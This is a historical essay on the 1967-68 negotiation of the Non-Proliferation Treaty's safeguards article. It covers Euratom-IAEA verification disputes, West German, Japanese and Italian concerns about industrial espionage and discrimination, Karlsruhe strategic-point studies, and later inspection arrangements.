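Washington had some influence because France depended on American fuel, which the United States supplied to the Community through Euratom and under Euratom's safeguards. Fisher wanted Rusk to tell Brandt that this arrangement would continue. Leddy objected that the West Germans already knew how dependent France was and would probably leak the message to Paris. ACDA won the argument. On 20 October the American ambassador in Bonn, George McGhee, assured the Foreign Ministry orally that the United States did not intend to return to a separate inspection arrangement with France. Continuing to supply fuel through Euratom would help keep its inspectors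 in France, at least as long as France needed American fuel.

Couve de Murville's claim that Euratom could not act without France also suggested that France might veto any agreement with the IAEA. But Goldschmidt told the American representative in Vienna that France would not object to one once the treaty was signed. The American ambassador to the European Communities, Robert Schaetzel, saw signs that Euratom might be able to decide by qualified majority.

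Washington then asked McGhee to suggest that the West German government try to persuade the French. McGhee asked Washington to reconsider because he thought that the West Germans held the United States responsible for the treaty and that appeals to their duty would "fall on deaf ears".

### Bookkeepers and accountants

Soviet officials dismissed Euratom's safeguards as "self-inspection". When Thompson delivered Rusk's message in November 1967, Gromyko told him that the Soviet Union did not like verification "en famille" (within the family). Thompson replied that Euratom's members would themselves want to be sure there were no loopholes. Gromyko answered that the Soviet Union was not a member and refused to be excluded from verification.

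Thompson had a point, since a Dutch or Belgian inspector had good reason to watch a West German plant closely. But the treaty also had to reassure countries outside Euratom, and they would have had only Euratom's word. According to a case study from ODI, a London think tank, Euratom's system prevented the Soviet Union from checking the country it most mistrusted. In response, the Soviet Union and the Eastern European states refused to allow international inspectors on their own territory, which weakened the Soviet case for IAEA inspection elsewhere. Samuel De Palma of the American delegation told a Soviet colleague that the Soviet government could hardly insist on IAEA safeguards for others when it accepted no controls itself.

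Fisher drew the comparison with a company's accounts to try to satisfy both sides. Outside accountants test a company's existing books rather than keep a second set, so that people with no reason to trust the company can rely on its accounts. Similarly, Euratom's inspectors would continue their routine work, and the IAEA would check enough of it to vouch for it to the rest of the world. Fisher also had a practical reason to divide the work this way, because the treaty would add so much to the IAEA's workload that it would have to rely heavily on Euratom anyway.

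The comparison with outside accountants did not settle what the IAEA could inspect. Accountants who may only read the ledgers cannot tell whether the goods are in the warehouse. Gromyko believed the IAEA would see only Euratom's papers, whereas the Americans assumed it could also check the nuclear material itself.

### The five principles

On 24 October 1967 the foreign ministers of Euratom's five non-nuclear members agreed on what Article III had to protect. Their experts completed the wording three days later. The U.S. State Department history gives the text, which comes to this:

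1. Safeguards under the treaty apply to nuclear material and not to facilities.
2. In Euratom's member states, they apply on the basis of an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.
3. Under that agreement the IAEA verifies Euratom's safeguards, and the two organisations negotiate how it does so.
4. Until they conclude the agreement, the treaty's rules on supply do not affect any party's existing obligations to Euratom or its members.
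5. Nothing in Article III, such as a time limit, may weaken Euratom's position in the negotiations.

The first principle would limit how much of a plant an inspector needed to see, which mattered to companies with trade secrets. Roshchin saw a risk that a country might build a plant and fail to declare any material there, on the pretext that the plant was for export. Fisher did not find it credible that a state would try this with a major industrial installation.

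The fifth principle was a response to the "guillotine", the three-year deadline in the American draft of March 1967. If the talks had not succeeded by the deadline, the Agency's full safeguards would have applied. Supporters of full safeguards could therefore have let the talks run out, while Euratom would have had to choose between poor terms and losing its special arrangement.

The West German delegate told NATO in September that the real difficulty was the obligation to introduce IAEA safeguards, rather than the time limit. A month later Brandt accepted the time periods in the Soviet draft. Washington argued that Euratom would be in a good bargaining position, because the IAEA could not apply safeguards in Euratom's member countries until the two organisations had agreed.

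The Belgian government was more worried about fuel. The United States had agreed to supply Euratom until 1995, but if the talks with the IAEA failed, Article III's export rule might stop the deliveries. That could compel Euratom to give in as effectively as a guillotine clause would. The fourth principle covered only the period before an agreement, so Belgium repeatedly asked what would happen if the two sides never reached one.

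Britain replied that it could go on supplying a state that was still negotiating in good faith. Washington called failure a "largely theoretical possibility". In March 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission drafted a letter to Euratom about future supplies. The State Department and ACDA wanted it to mention that the United States expected an agreement with the IAEA. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that this would look like a condition and make the Europeans less willing to accept the treaty. Rusk left that statement out, so the letter contained no threat, but it was not an unconditional guarantee either.

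### Five governments with different aims

The five governments could agree on principles but not on a text. The Netherlands was the keenest on the treaty. In September 1967 its representative said his government would sign if three drafting points were settled to its satisfaction and there was a public understanding that Euratom and the IAEA could work out the controls between them. The Dutch were willing to accept the words "IAEA safeguards" in the article, despite the Commission's warning. In May 1968 they told the General Assembly that the treaty was compatible with their obligations under Euratom, and Belgium and Luxembourg endorsed the statement.

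Belgium wanted the treaty too but stayed closer to West Germany on the wording. On a flight to Brussels in October, the Belgian expert Albert Willot showed Fisher a draft that the two governments were thinking of presenting together. The Benelux countries had also suggested protecting themselves by signing the treaty with a statement that they would not ratify it until Euratom had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA.

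Italy's main complaint was unequal treatment. Gaja argued that the Italian constitution did not allow the government to accept obligations without adequate return. Italy also wanted the treaty to recognise Euratom's safeguards as equivalent to the Agency's, but it would not agree to a common Euratom text. Its Foreign Ministry preferred to let the Americans negotiate the language with Moscow, and hoped Washington would give Italy some credit for the result.

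In January 1968, with Article III nearly settled, the Italians asked that the treaty enter into force only after 80 ratifications, including those of the ten countries with the most nuclear power capacity. American officials calculated that such conditions could give West Germany, Italy, India, Israel, South Africa and other countries a veto. The Italians dropped the idea, but the American embassy in Rome reported that they still regarded the treaty as unpleasant medicine.

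West Germany asked for the most. It wanted the treaty to provide explicitly for verification of Euratom's system and rejected any text that used the term "IAEA safeguards". Unlike the Benelux governments, it also wanted this settled in the article itself. Brandt dismissed relying on reservations at ratification as a "makeshift".

### Brandt, Rusk and the opponents in Bonn

A coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) governed West Germany. McGhee reported that the SPD supported the treaty, the CSU opposed it and the CDU was divided, so the outcome depended on the CDU. Opponents called the treaty the *Atomsperrvertrag*, roughly the "atom-blocking treaty". Schrafstetter (1999) explains in *Die dritte Atommacht* that this name wrongly implied the treaty would stop the spread of civil nuclear technology as well as weapons.

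Relations with Washington were already strained. The West German press had obtained the American draft in January 1967 and attacked it fiercely. By March, ACDA was preparing an answer to charges from Chancellor Kiesinger, and one of its officials wrote that the Americans were now "victimized" by their earlier support for German interests (ACDA, 1967).

On 12 October Science Minister Gerhard Stoltenberg and Karl Carstens, the state secretary for defence, reportedly advised Kiesinger to sink the treaty. They argued that the treaty would undermine Euratom and that France would then escape inspection. Brandt persuaded Kiesinger to take a more moderate line.

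Brandt's letter to Rusk the next day was still firm. He wrote that his government had already dropped its demand for safeguards on all countries, and then its demand that the treaty guarantee equal treatment in peaceful uses. It would accept voluntary inspection in the United States and Britain, with France under Euratom's controls alone. But it could go no further than the verification arrangement in the earlier American draft, and it would not accept "double controls" by Euratom and the IAEA. Brandt was "astonished" that people were criticising West Germany for being faithful to the Euratom treaty.

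Rusk's reply reached Bonn on 20 October. He repeated an assurance from May that, if necessary, the United States would submit its own earlier draft and let the Soviets take the blame for the failure to agree. He also warned that if the General Assembly received an incomplete treaty, a large majority would probably support the earlier Soviet version of Article III.

Fisher worried that the West Germans would use the letter to claim American backing for their amendments, which he considered impossible to negotiate with Moscow. He wanted to inform the other Euratom governments, but McGhee called this a grave risk to relations with all of them. The West German draft did not win the support of the other four, and Bonn did not press it.

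By late January 1968 the West German disarmament ambassador, Swidbert Schnippenkoetter, considered Article III largely satisfactory as a basis for talks with the IAEA. But Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss told Henry Kissinger in Bonn that month that he still meant to resign from the cabinet if West Germany signed the treaty. By March Strauss had stopped threatening to break up the coalition, but his government was now asking for protection against nuclear blackmail and for a presidential declaration on the defence of Europe.

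American officials had suspected for some time that the objections to inspection were not the main issue. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a background paper for President Johnson's visit to Bonn that April, traced West Germany's difficulties with the treaty to "one basic unspoken consideration". According to the paper, Bonn did not want to give up access to atomic weapons for ever without some prospect that Moscow would stop opposing German reunification.

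Other evidence complicates this. In October 1966 the head of the German planning staff told Thomson that his government would sign even without progress on reunification, if the treaty allowed joint nuclear defence and dealt with the problem of East Germany. He is not reported to have mentioned inspectors, but the superpowers had not yet exchanged drafts that made safeguards compulsory. The Dutch, who wanted the treaty, shared the concern for Euratom, so it was more than a cover for military ambitions.

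Brandt had few enthusiastic allies even after his success in October. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who believed that not one of the top 50 or 60 West German politicians and officials supported the treaty, though many sceptics advocated signing it. The coalition stayed together partly because Kiesinger was willing to postpone the decision.

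### Where Washington drew the line

On 21 November 1967 the West German government sent Washington its comments on the latest American draft. It wanted the Soviet Union to pledge good conduct over the talks between Euratom and the IAEA, and the United States to promise not to ratify the treaty until those talks had succeeded. It also proposed that states that refused safeguards should not share in the treaty's rights. Fisher thought the French would take this as a provocation and the Soviets would reject it.

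Fisher was more concerned about what Bonn seemed to mean by "verification". He told Rusk that Bonn appeared to want an arrangement in which the IAEA "cannot have any inspectors at all" in the Euratom area. This was his interpretation; the summary of the West German paper in the U.S. State Department history contains no such explicit demand. He had always understood verification to mean that Euratom's inspectors would keep a place within a worldwide system under the IAEA.

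Fisher argued that the United States could not defend the idea that nuclear arms control inspections stopped at Euratom's borders. It was itself proposing to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, which would also need inspectors. If inspections did stop there, the West would have to tell the world that its own refusal of inspection was blocking arms control. He thought the United States should make this argument forcefully to the West German government, and doubted that the West Germans would dispute it in public.

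Rusk decided not to send Brandt the letter Fisher recommended. In December Kiesinger told McGhee that his own friendly letter to Johnson superseded the November paper, so Washington apparently did not have to answer the paper.

In January 1968, De Palma told Schnippenkoetter that, in his personal opinion, the IAEA would need the same right of access to nuclear material in Euratom countries as in other non-nuclear states, with that access regulated to take account of Euratom's records and safeguards. Schnippenkoetter agreed "in a general way" but expected difficult negotiations.

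On 29 February the European Commission asked the member governments to approve informal contacts with the IAEA. France objected that the treaty concerned only the members interested in it. The Dutch called the proposal premature, but American officials believed they also feared that the Commission might adopt the West German preference for checks on paper. The governments postponed the contacts until after the General Assembly's debate, and Euratom and the IAEA did not conclude their agreement until 1973.

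## Was industrial espionage a real danger?

An inspector would learn little of use to a competitor from an ordinary power station, but could learn more from a fuel factory or an enrichment plant. West German and Japanese companies hoped to compete in both fuel production and enrichment. Goldschmidt names Japan and West Germany as the main countries to argue that inspection of all their nuclear activities would expose them to industrial espionage.

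### What an inspector might learn

The fullest technical account of the fear came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where Wolf Häfele led West Germany's work on fast breeders, reactors designed to make more plutonium than they consume. *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy* (Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele, May 1968) ranked plants by how much an inspector could learn there. Reactors were the least sensitive, because a visit would not reveal trade secrets quickly. Reprocessing plants were more sensitive because, although the basic chemistry was public, details such as how the operator changed the plutonium's chemical state were commercially valuable. Factories making plutonium fuel were more sensitive still. Enrichment plants were the most sensitive, since they were the most likely to use new and highly confidential technology.

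The Karlsruhe group also tried to put a price on small advantages. They expected a nuclear power station of the late 1970s to cost more to build than a coal-fired one but much less to fuel: 1.75 mills per kilowatt-hour against 4.1, where a mill is a tenth of a cent. For a breeder they expected only 1.0. Cheap fuel was therefore the whole commercial case for nuclear power. If fuel for a breeder of 1,000 megawatts cost 0.1 mill more, then over 30 years, at 80 per cent of full output, the extra cost would be

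$$10^6\ \text{kW} \times 0.8 \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times 30 \times 0.0001 \approx 21\ \text{million dollars}$$

At 7 per cent interest, a difference of 0.1 mill per kilowatt-hour in the cost of a plant's electricity is worth 8.6 million dollars on the day the plant opens. A rise in the cost of making the fuel from 100 to 130 dollars a kilogram would be enough to cause that difference. Rival bids for a 100-million-dollar plant usually differed by no more than 5 million, so it could decide who got the order.

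Gmelin and colleagues used these figures mostly to argue that inspectors must not slow a factory down. The figures also explain why a company would guard a minor improvement in its production line, but they don't show that an inspector counting fuel could discover one.

German diplomats disagreed about how much industrial espionage still mattered. In New York in May 1968, Ambassador Schnippenkoetter told Australian officials that it was no longer an issue. His colleague Rolf Ramisch contradicted him, according to a cable from Australia's Mission to the United Nations (1968). Ramisch said that West German industry still considered espionage a major concern in making and processing fuel, because marginal adjustments to the fuel paid off over many years. He said some American fuel companies felt the same. Both men were encouraging the Australians to be difficult about the treaty, so Ramisch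 had a reason to keep raising the issue. But he is unlikely to have contradicted his ambassador in front of foreign officials if he only wanted a pretext.

Ramisch also mentioned that the Soviet Union was already training scientists from non-nuclear countries as IAEA inspectors. He complained that the Agency might give too much weight to Soviet views of what the treaty prohibited. He is not reported to have accused these trainees of spying.

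The same conversation covered gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. West Germany was developing them with the Netherlands, and Japan had its own programme. The United States wanted Japan to classify the work as secret, but the Japanese government said its constitution gave it no power to do so. Japanese centrifuge engineers therefore had less state protection than American ones, whatever the Agency did.

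Unlike West Germany, Japan already had the Agency's inspectors in its plants. In November 1967 Herbert Scoville, an assistant director of ACDA, took a team of American experts to Tokyo. The Japanese told them that their industry feared espionage, and pointed out that the Euratom countries were reluctant to admit the Agency at all. They said it would be "completely unbearable" if the treaty obstructed Japanese research and development.

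According to the U.S. State Department history, Scoville replied that safeguards under the treaty would not differ greatly from the ones Japan already had. He called the extension to all nuclear activities a minor difference. He said that America's experience of IAEA inspection had been quite satisfactory and that its industry would not object to more. President Johnson was also planning to open American civil plants to the Agency. The Japanese were not entirely satisfied and wanted an overall review of the safeguards system once the treaty came into effect.

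They also asked whether the treaty might ban fast breeders. Scoville said it would not, and in March 1968 the United States confirmed in writing that neither power reactors nor Japan's fast critical assembly, an experimental installation, counted as explosive devices. Japan was also free to research enrichment, but the United States would not share information about its own gaseous-diffusion plants, which used an older enrichment method, even with an ally, because they were directly linked to weapons.

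The fear of industrial espionage lasted in Japan until ratification. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) named Professor Nozawa of the Tokyo Institute of Technology among those who believed that inspection would leak industrial secrets and hold back the nuclear industry. The ministry answered that almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through its agreements with suppliers, and that the treaty's safeguards were simpler. This reply is strong for existing plants, since staying out of the treaty would not have kept inspectors out of them. It is weaker for future plants using Japanese technology and material, which the supplier agreements might never have covered.

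### Inspecting materials and not facilities

Japan, like Euratom's members, wanted safeguards to apply to nuclear material and not to the plant around it. Inspectors checking material need to know only what affects the measurement, whereas almost any question about how a plant works is relevant to inspectors checking the plant itself.

The Soviet draft of 1 September 1967 extended the safeguards procedures to "facilities containing or to contain such materials". West Germany, Italy and Japan objected. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969) records that the Japanese ambassadors Aoki and Tanaka asked Fisher on 16 September and Roshchin on 18 September to limit safeguards to materials and exclude facilities.

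In conversation Tanaka asked for less. He agreed in principle that inspectors should look at a facility if they could not otherwise verify the material effectively. But Japanese industry disliked the Agency's existing rules, and he worried that the Soviet wording would prevent changes to those rules and let Moscow demand the inspection of every facility. Roshchin answered that the wording came from the Agency's safeguards document. Foster had already told the Soviets that bombs were made from the material, and that a clause about material would still let inspectors into the places that held it.

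Fisher proposed to keep the Soviet sentence but add that inspection of facilities had the "sole purpose" of making safeguards on the material effective. American officials preferred to drop the sentence, and did so in their draft of 2 November. They objected that it prejudged a question the Agency's members were still discussing and would make it harder to adopt less intrusive inspections later.

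The Japanese Foreign Ministry counted this in 1969 as a demand that the negotiators had adopted. That overstated what Japan had won, because Article III still applies to material "produced, processed or used in any principal nuclear facility", so inspectors do go into the plants. Japan had gained a basis for arguing about how much they could ask to see inside.

It could also appeal to a principle in the treaty's preamble, which supports research into safeguarding the flow of nuclear material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". A strategic point is a place where material has to pass and where an inspector, or ideally a machine, can measure it. That passage was already in the drafts of August 1967, before the Japanese ambassadors made their request.

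West Germany probably had more influence on it. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a paper written for Johnson in April 1967, describes West German suggestions that Washington had already put into its draft, and this paragraph matches what the Karlsruhe laboratory was working on. Bork, Gupta and colleagues (1971) date the start of the laboratory's safeguards project to 1967 in the project's annual report, *Jahresbericht 1970 des Projektes Spaltstoffflußkontrolle*.

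A preamble imposes no duties of its own, but between September 1967 and January 1968 the treaty's drafters added a reference to it in the third paragraph of Article III. That paragraph forbids safeguards from hampering a country's development, and in the final text it also requires them to comply with the "principle of safeguarding set forth in the Preamble". Governments negotiating with the Agency could therefore cite the preamble's reference to strategic points as part of what they had agreed to.

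### Through a reprocessing plant

The Karlsruhe group assumed that nobody could reliably find a secret bomb factory, so it concluded that inspectors should make sure material in civil use stays there. Inspectors could check that a building has only one entrance and one exit for fuel, measure the material at strategic points, and periodically take inventory. If fuel can't enter or leave any other way and the measurements at the doors are accurate, inspectors don't have to follow the material through the plant.

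An inspector could estimate how much plutonium had formed in a reactor's fuel from its power output, but getting within 1 or 2 per cent would require almost every detail of the reactor's design and operation. Gmelin and colleagues called this approach a "dead end road". It was enough to check that each spent fuel element reached a reprocessing plant and to measure the plutonium there once the fuel had dissolved, so inspectors would need to pry much less into the reactor itself.

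A companion study from July 1968 works this out for the reprocessing plant itself. von Baeckmann, Gmelin and colleagues (1968), in *Fissile Material Flow Control at Strategic Points in a Reprocessing Plant*, put inspectors at these places:

| Place | What they check | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel store | That every element received goes on to the dissolver | No plutonium measured |
| Input vessel | Volume and plutonium content of the dissolved fuel | 1 to 2 per cent |
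| Acid returning to the input vessel | Plutonium carried back into the process | About 3 per cent |
| Product exit | Purified plutonium and uranium | 0.2 to 0.25 per cent |
| Waste exits | Small losses in highly radioactive liquid | 10 to 20 per cent |

The company's secrets were in the equipment that separated the plutonium, between the input vessel and the exits. Inspectors would not see this equipment in operation. It always held some plutonium, but not indefinitely, because the operator had to return at least 98 or 99 per cent to the customer. Plants of this kind washed out their equipment about twice a year anyway. The remaining plutonium then left through the exits, where inspectors could measure it and complete their accounts.

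Measurement is weakest at the input vessel, where the liquid is intensely radioactive and its volume is hard to measure. Von Baeckmann and colleagues simulated two batches of fuel, one containing 132 kilograms of plutonium, typical of ordinary reactors, and the other 1,050 kilograms, typical of fast breeders. With a 1 per cent error in each input measurement, the uncertainty in the whole account was 1.37 kilograms for the first batch and 6.81 kilograms for the second. With a 2 per cent error, it rose to 2.59 and 12.84 kilograms.

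The last of these figures is larger than the Agency's 8-kilogram threshold for a bomb. The study used a wide margin of four standard deviations, which errors would exceed less than once in 10,000 cases. At the more usual two standard deviations, the uncertainty is still 6.4 kilograms. For the breeder industry that Häfele wanted to build, checks at the doors alone would be adequate only if the measurements there were very good.

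More access would help. The authors considered two further measurement points inside the plant, one of them at the tanks that hold plutonium solution before its final purification. After the tanks, the plutonium is much less radioactive and easier to steal. Measuring it at the tanks would give the later stages their own, more accurate account. The authors thought sampling the tanks "may not cause an intolerable intrusion". But an operator might want to send material back to earlier stages, which would complicate the measurements.

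Changing the distance between strategic points could therefore make the scheme stricter or looser. Gmelin and colleagues wanted to begin with the entrances and exits and add other points only as needed to meet a fixed standard, for example 95 per cent confidence that the account balanced to within 2 per cent. No existing inspectorate had such a standard, and they complained that this left inspectors' demands "open ended". A company could accept a known burden more easily than inspectors who might always ask for more.

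A percentage is a poor standard for large plants, though, because 2 per cent of 1,050 kilograms is still 21 kilograms. In New York, Ramisch made the same objection to the Agency's existing methods, saying that 1 or 2 per cent of the world's expected plutonium output in 1980 would be enough for several hundred weapons. He concluded that "black box" instruments were urgently needed. Ramisch, a West German official, was worried about espionage but also believed that the Agency's inspections were too inaccurate, and he hoped that better machines would solve both problems.

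An account of this kind also reveals a theft only after it has happened, and somebody might build a hidden outlet inside the plant. The Karlsruhe group replied that inspectors could check the building once during construction, and that designers could help by separating the dissolver from the rest of a reprocessing plant, or a fuel factory's storage area from its production area. The group argued that safeguards could make diversion improbable but not impossible.

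The 1971 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, included strategic points, and Japan's agreement follows that model. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977) requires the Agency to make "every effort" to use instruments at strategic points, but only "to the extent that present or future technology permits". The Agency must also concentrate on the stages where material could readily be made into a weapon and do as little as possible elsewhere. West Germany had earlier suggested something similar for natural uranium, which it thought needed only statistical checks, but the Americans were not interested.

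### Confidentiality and the right to refuse

Strategic points limit what inspectors see. Other clauses in Japan's agreement deal with what they may do with it and who they may be.

The Agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass anything it learns to another state, organisation or person. It can ask only for the minimum information about a plant that it needs for safeguards. If the Japanese government considers a design particularly sensitive, the Agency's staff must examine the papers in Japan and leave them there, so that no copy is kept in Vienna.

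The confidentiality rule has an exception for the Agency's staff and its governing Board. The Agency may give the Board specific information if this is necessary to carry out the agreement. The Board consists of governments, which in those years included the Soviet Union's, so a Japanese manufacturer had some reason to worry about the exception. But the Board has to judge whether a country has met its obligations, and it can normally do that without knowing how the country's fuel pellets are made.

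The agreement keeps the older rule that the government must approve each inspector. The government can also object at any later time, and the Agency then has to propose somebody else. The matter goes to the Board only if repeated refusals would impede inspections. Japan could therefore turn away an engineer who had worked for a competitor without proving anything against him.

In January 1975 the Japanese Foreign Ministry said in an internal briefing, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, that the 1971 model already improved the protection of industrial secrets, and that Japan's own talks with the Agency were meant to ensure that none leaked. It concluded that joining the treaty carried "no risk" of hindering peaceful nuclear energy. The ministry was arguing for ratification, and the clauses don't quite support its claim, because they forbid inspectors to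 pass on what they have seen but can't make them forget it.

### Inspectors, employees and centrifuges

An industry employee, not an inspector, committed the most damaging theft of civil nuclear technology on record. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for an engineering firm in Amsterdam. The firm was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up. Khan's job included translating technical documents and gave him access to centrifuge designs. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, went on to lead its enrichment programme, and later sold the technology to other countries.

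Khan had years in the industry, with drawings to study and colleagues to ask, whereas an IAEA inspector has an escort, a limited task and a few days on the site. None of the famous thefts of nuclear technology came about through an inspection. This suggests that inspections are unlikely to cause large losses, such as the theft of a complete centrifuge design. It is weaker evidence about the small improvements that worried the fuel companies, because a company that lost one might never find out how, or might not want to disclose the loss.

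In 1981 Roger Richter, an American inspector at the Agency, resigned and told a US Senate committee that safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from misusing its Osirak reactor. He was exposing what he saw as a failure of inspection, and no company lost a trade secret. But his testimony showed that an inspector might put his duty to his country, as he understood it, before the Agency's rules.

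Centrifuge plants were also the hardest case for strategic points. A plant that makes reactor fuel can produce uranium for weapons if its operator reconnects the machines or brings in undeclared uranium. Measuring the declared material as it entered and left the plant might not reveal this. Inspectors needed to see inside the centrifuge halls, the part of the plant that its owners most wanted to hide.

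Between 1980 and 1983 the Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the centrifuge halls, but a limited number of times a year they could ask to enter without advance warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. That gave staff time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the pipework. Inside, the inspectors could look for altered connections and other signs that the plant was making highly enriched uranium.

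Brazil reopened the argument in 2004 at its new enrichment plant at Resende, where it had put up screens to hide the centrifuges from inspectors. It said it was protecting technology developed in Brazil, but some outsiders suspected that the screens concealed a design with foreign origins. After months of negotiation, the Agency agreed that the centrifuges could stay covered if inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around them. The pipes show how the plant is arranged and where the uranium goes, while most of what a competitor would want to copy is inside the centrifuge casing.

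## Why were the nuclear-weapon states exempt?

West German and Japanese companies would have had less reason to fear the Agency's inspectors if they had also inspected American and British competitors. The West German and Japanese governments called the exemption "discrimination", a word that covered two complaints. The first was unequal status, because five states could keep nuclear weapons and everybody else had to give them up. The second was unequal burden, because only states without weapons had to open their civil nuclear industry to inspection, with the costs and exposure that involved.

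Brandt accepted that the treaty would divide states into two groups "for the time being" in his letter to Rusk of 13 October 1967, which the U.S. State Department history quotes. But he objected to adding to the disadvantage of the non-nuclear states by "placing controls only on them concerning peaceful uses of atomic energy".

According to the National Security Archive, American intelligence reported in 1968 that Italians were strongly dissatisfied with the treaty because it gave non-nuclear nations "second-class status". Inspections of American power stations could not have resolved this complaint, because Italy would still have had no bomb and no right to build one.

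### What an inspector could prove in a state with weapons

Safeguards check whether a state is keeping a promise. If plutonium went missing from a West German plant, West Germany might be breaking the treaty, whereas the United States could use plutonium from a civil plant in a bomb without breaking it. The United States also had military reactors that made plutonium for weapons, so it had little need to take any from civil plants. The nuclear-weapon states did promise not to pass weapons on, but inspectors could not verify that by measuring fuel in civil plants.

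In March 1968, Culver Gleysteen of ACDA made a version of this argument to Romania's Deputy Foreign Minister Macovescu. He said that Romania would be no safer if the Soviet Union accepted safeguards, and that what mattered for its security was inspection in the non-nuclear states. Romania had good reason to worry about the Soviet Union, but inspecting Soviet nuclear power stations would not have reduced the threat.

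The argument holds only because the treaty let the nuclear-weapon states go on producing material for weapons. Washington was itself proposing a cut-off in that production. Under a cut-off, civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states would have needed inspection too, because their plutonium could have replaced what the military reactors no longer made. Yugoslavia asked for a cut-off in April 1968, and Foster replied that the Soviets would not support one.

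American officials usually defended the exemption with a simpler argument, that Moscow would refuse anything else. Leddy told the Italians in September 1967 that the Soviets would not accept safeguards and that insisting on them would block the whole article. In February 1968 Washington told the Indian government that a binding duty on all nuclear parties would jeopardise "the adherence of one potential party", which the treaty could not do without.

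The successive drafts point the same way: Article III covered every party only as long as it asked almost nothing of them.

Moscow's reasons for refusing are less well documented than its refusal. Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, and in 1963 the superpowers failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban partly because they could not settle how many inspections to allow each year. Some Soviet reactors also produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. But Moscow could have exempted those reactors on security grounds and still opened its ordinary power stations to inspection, so military secrecy does not fully explain the refusal.

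### The burden on competitors

The non-nuclear states could accept all of this and still object. If inspection cost money or exposed secrets, it put inspected companies at a disadvantage against exempt ones, even if inspectors would have learned little at the exempt companies' plants. Goldschmidt reports that most of the industrialised non-nuclear states feared this kind of disadvantage. West Germany, Japan and Italy would not accept inspection unless they could be sure of exactly the same freedoms in civil nuclear energy as the nuclear powers.

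The direct cost of inspections was probably small. By the Karlsruhe group's figures, inspections that added $1 per kilogram to the cost of making fuel would put a supplier at a disadvantage of less than $300,000 over the life of a power station, which would rarely have decided an order. Companies worried mostly about stopped production lines and lost trade secrets, which could have cost them much more.

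Equal inspection would have exposed everyone to the same risks, but it would not have reduced the cost of inspection for a West German company. It also would not have removed another advantage that Goldschmidt mentions, the benefit that civil industry in the nuclear-weapon states drew from military work. The American enrichment plants that sold fuel to power companies had been built for the weapons programme, and inspection would not have made them any less useful.

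Inspecting the nuclear-weapon states would also have diverted inspectors from countries where a discrepancy might mean that a bomb was being built. The United States had a large civil nuclear industry, and inspectors would have had to measure its fuel. Equal treatment would therefore have reduced security, a drawback that the governments asking for it seldom mentioned.

### Six governments give way

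West Germany first asked for safeguards on all countries. In the October letter Brandt wrote that, in view of the Soviet demands, his government had "put aside the requirement of universality of safeguards". But it kept trying to reduce the inequality. Its representative at NATO had called discrimination a weak point in the Soviet position and wanted the Americans to keep pressing the issue.

That October, West Germany proposed an amendment removing the words "non-nuclear-weapon State" from the paragraph on exports. Peaceful nuclear trade between the nuclear powers, such as American fuel sold to France for a power station, would then have needed safeguards too. By the end of the month the West Germans had restored "non-nuclear-weapon" in parentheses, which suggests they were ready to bargain over it. In November they again asked for safeguards on all exports and credited the idea to Sweden.

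The United States had found the Swedish amendment "distinctly unhelpful", partly because it offended so many governments. Sweden stopped pressing for it before the negotiations ended. The changes Sweden proposed to the complete draft in February 1968 dealt with nuclear tests, disarmament, review conferences and peaceful explosions. The superpowers accepted those on tests, disarmament and reviews.

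On 13 September 1967 Canada's representative told NATO that his government would reconsider its objections to discriminatory safeguards, because the Soviets were not going to accept inspection. Its condition was that the United States and Britain publicly promise to accept safeguards on their own peaceful nuclear activities.

Japan was the most persistent in asking that nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards. Its Foreign Ministry lists four occasions between April and September 1967 on which ministers or ambassadors made the request to the Americans or the Soviets. Japan's representative repeated it at the United Nations in May 1968, four months after the superpowers had settled the article. In its review of October 1969, the ministry blamed the failure on the Soviet Union's "stubborn refusal". It called the request the only Japanese argument that had not been adopted, although according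 to the same review the treaty also left out Japan's request on peaceful explosions. The Japan Times, citing declassified documents, reports that Japan raised equality with the nuclear powers again in 1969 and, after American resistance, asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom.

Italy never formally conceded. In October 1967 its representative told NATO that his government still felt strongly about discrimination and was not satisfied with what the Americans and British were offering. By the following February Italy was seeking better terms elsewhere in the treaty, and the amendments it submitted in Geneva concerned fuel supplies, review conferences and the right to withdraw. President Saragat had already told the Americans that Italy would sign an improved text, though without enthusiasm.

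Romania was the only Communist member of the Geneva committee with serious objections to the treaty. Macovescu told the Americans in March 1968 that there should be effective controls on nuclear and non-nuclear signatories alike. Gleysteen answered that the Soviets would not conclude a treaty on those terms.

The amendments Romania submitted on 8 March would instead have limited inspection to those peaceful activities of non-nuclear states that might lead to weapons. They would also have had the UN Security Council supervise foreign military bases in those states, to keep the hosts from obtaining nuclear weapons from the bases. Neither superpower would consider this. In April another Romanian deputy foreign minister told the American ambassador that his government did not mean to delay the treaty, and Romania signed it the day it opened for signature.

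### The American and British offers

Johnson had said in a message on the negotiations that the treaty must be "equitable as between the nuclear and the nonnuclear-weapon powers". With a binding duty ruled out, his government could only volunteer to open its peaceful activities to inspection. The allies knew of the offer well before it was public. In September 1967 the West German ambassador to NATO said it made the American draft less discriminatory than the Soviet one. In October Foster told the West German ambassador in Washington that, if the United States opened its peaceful activities to the Agency, nobody would be asking Euratom to accept more than the Americans did.

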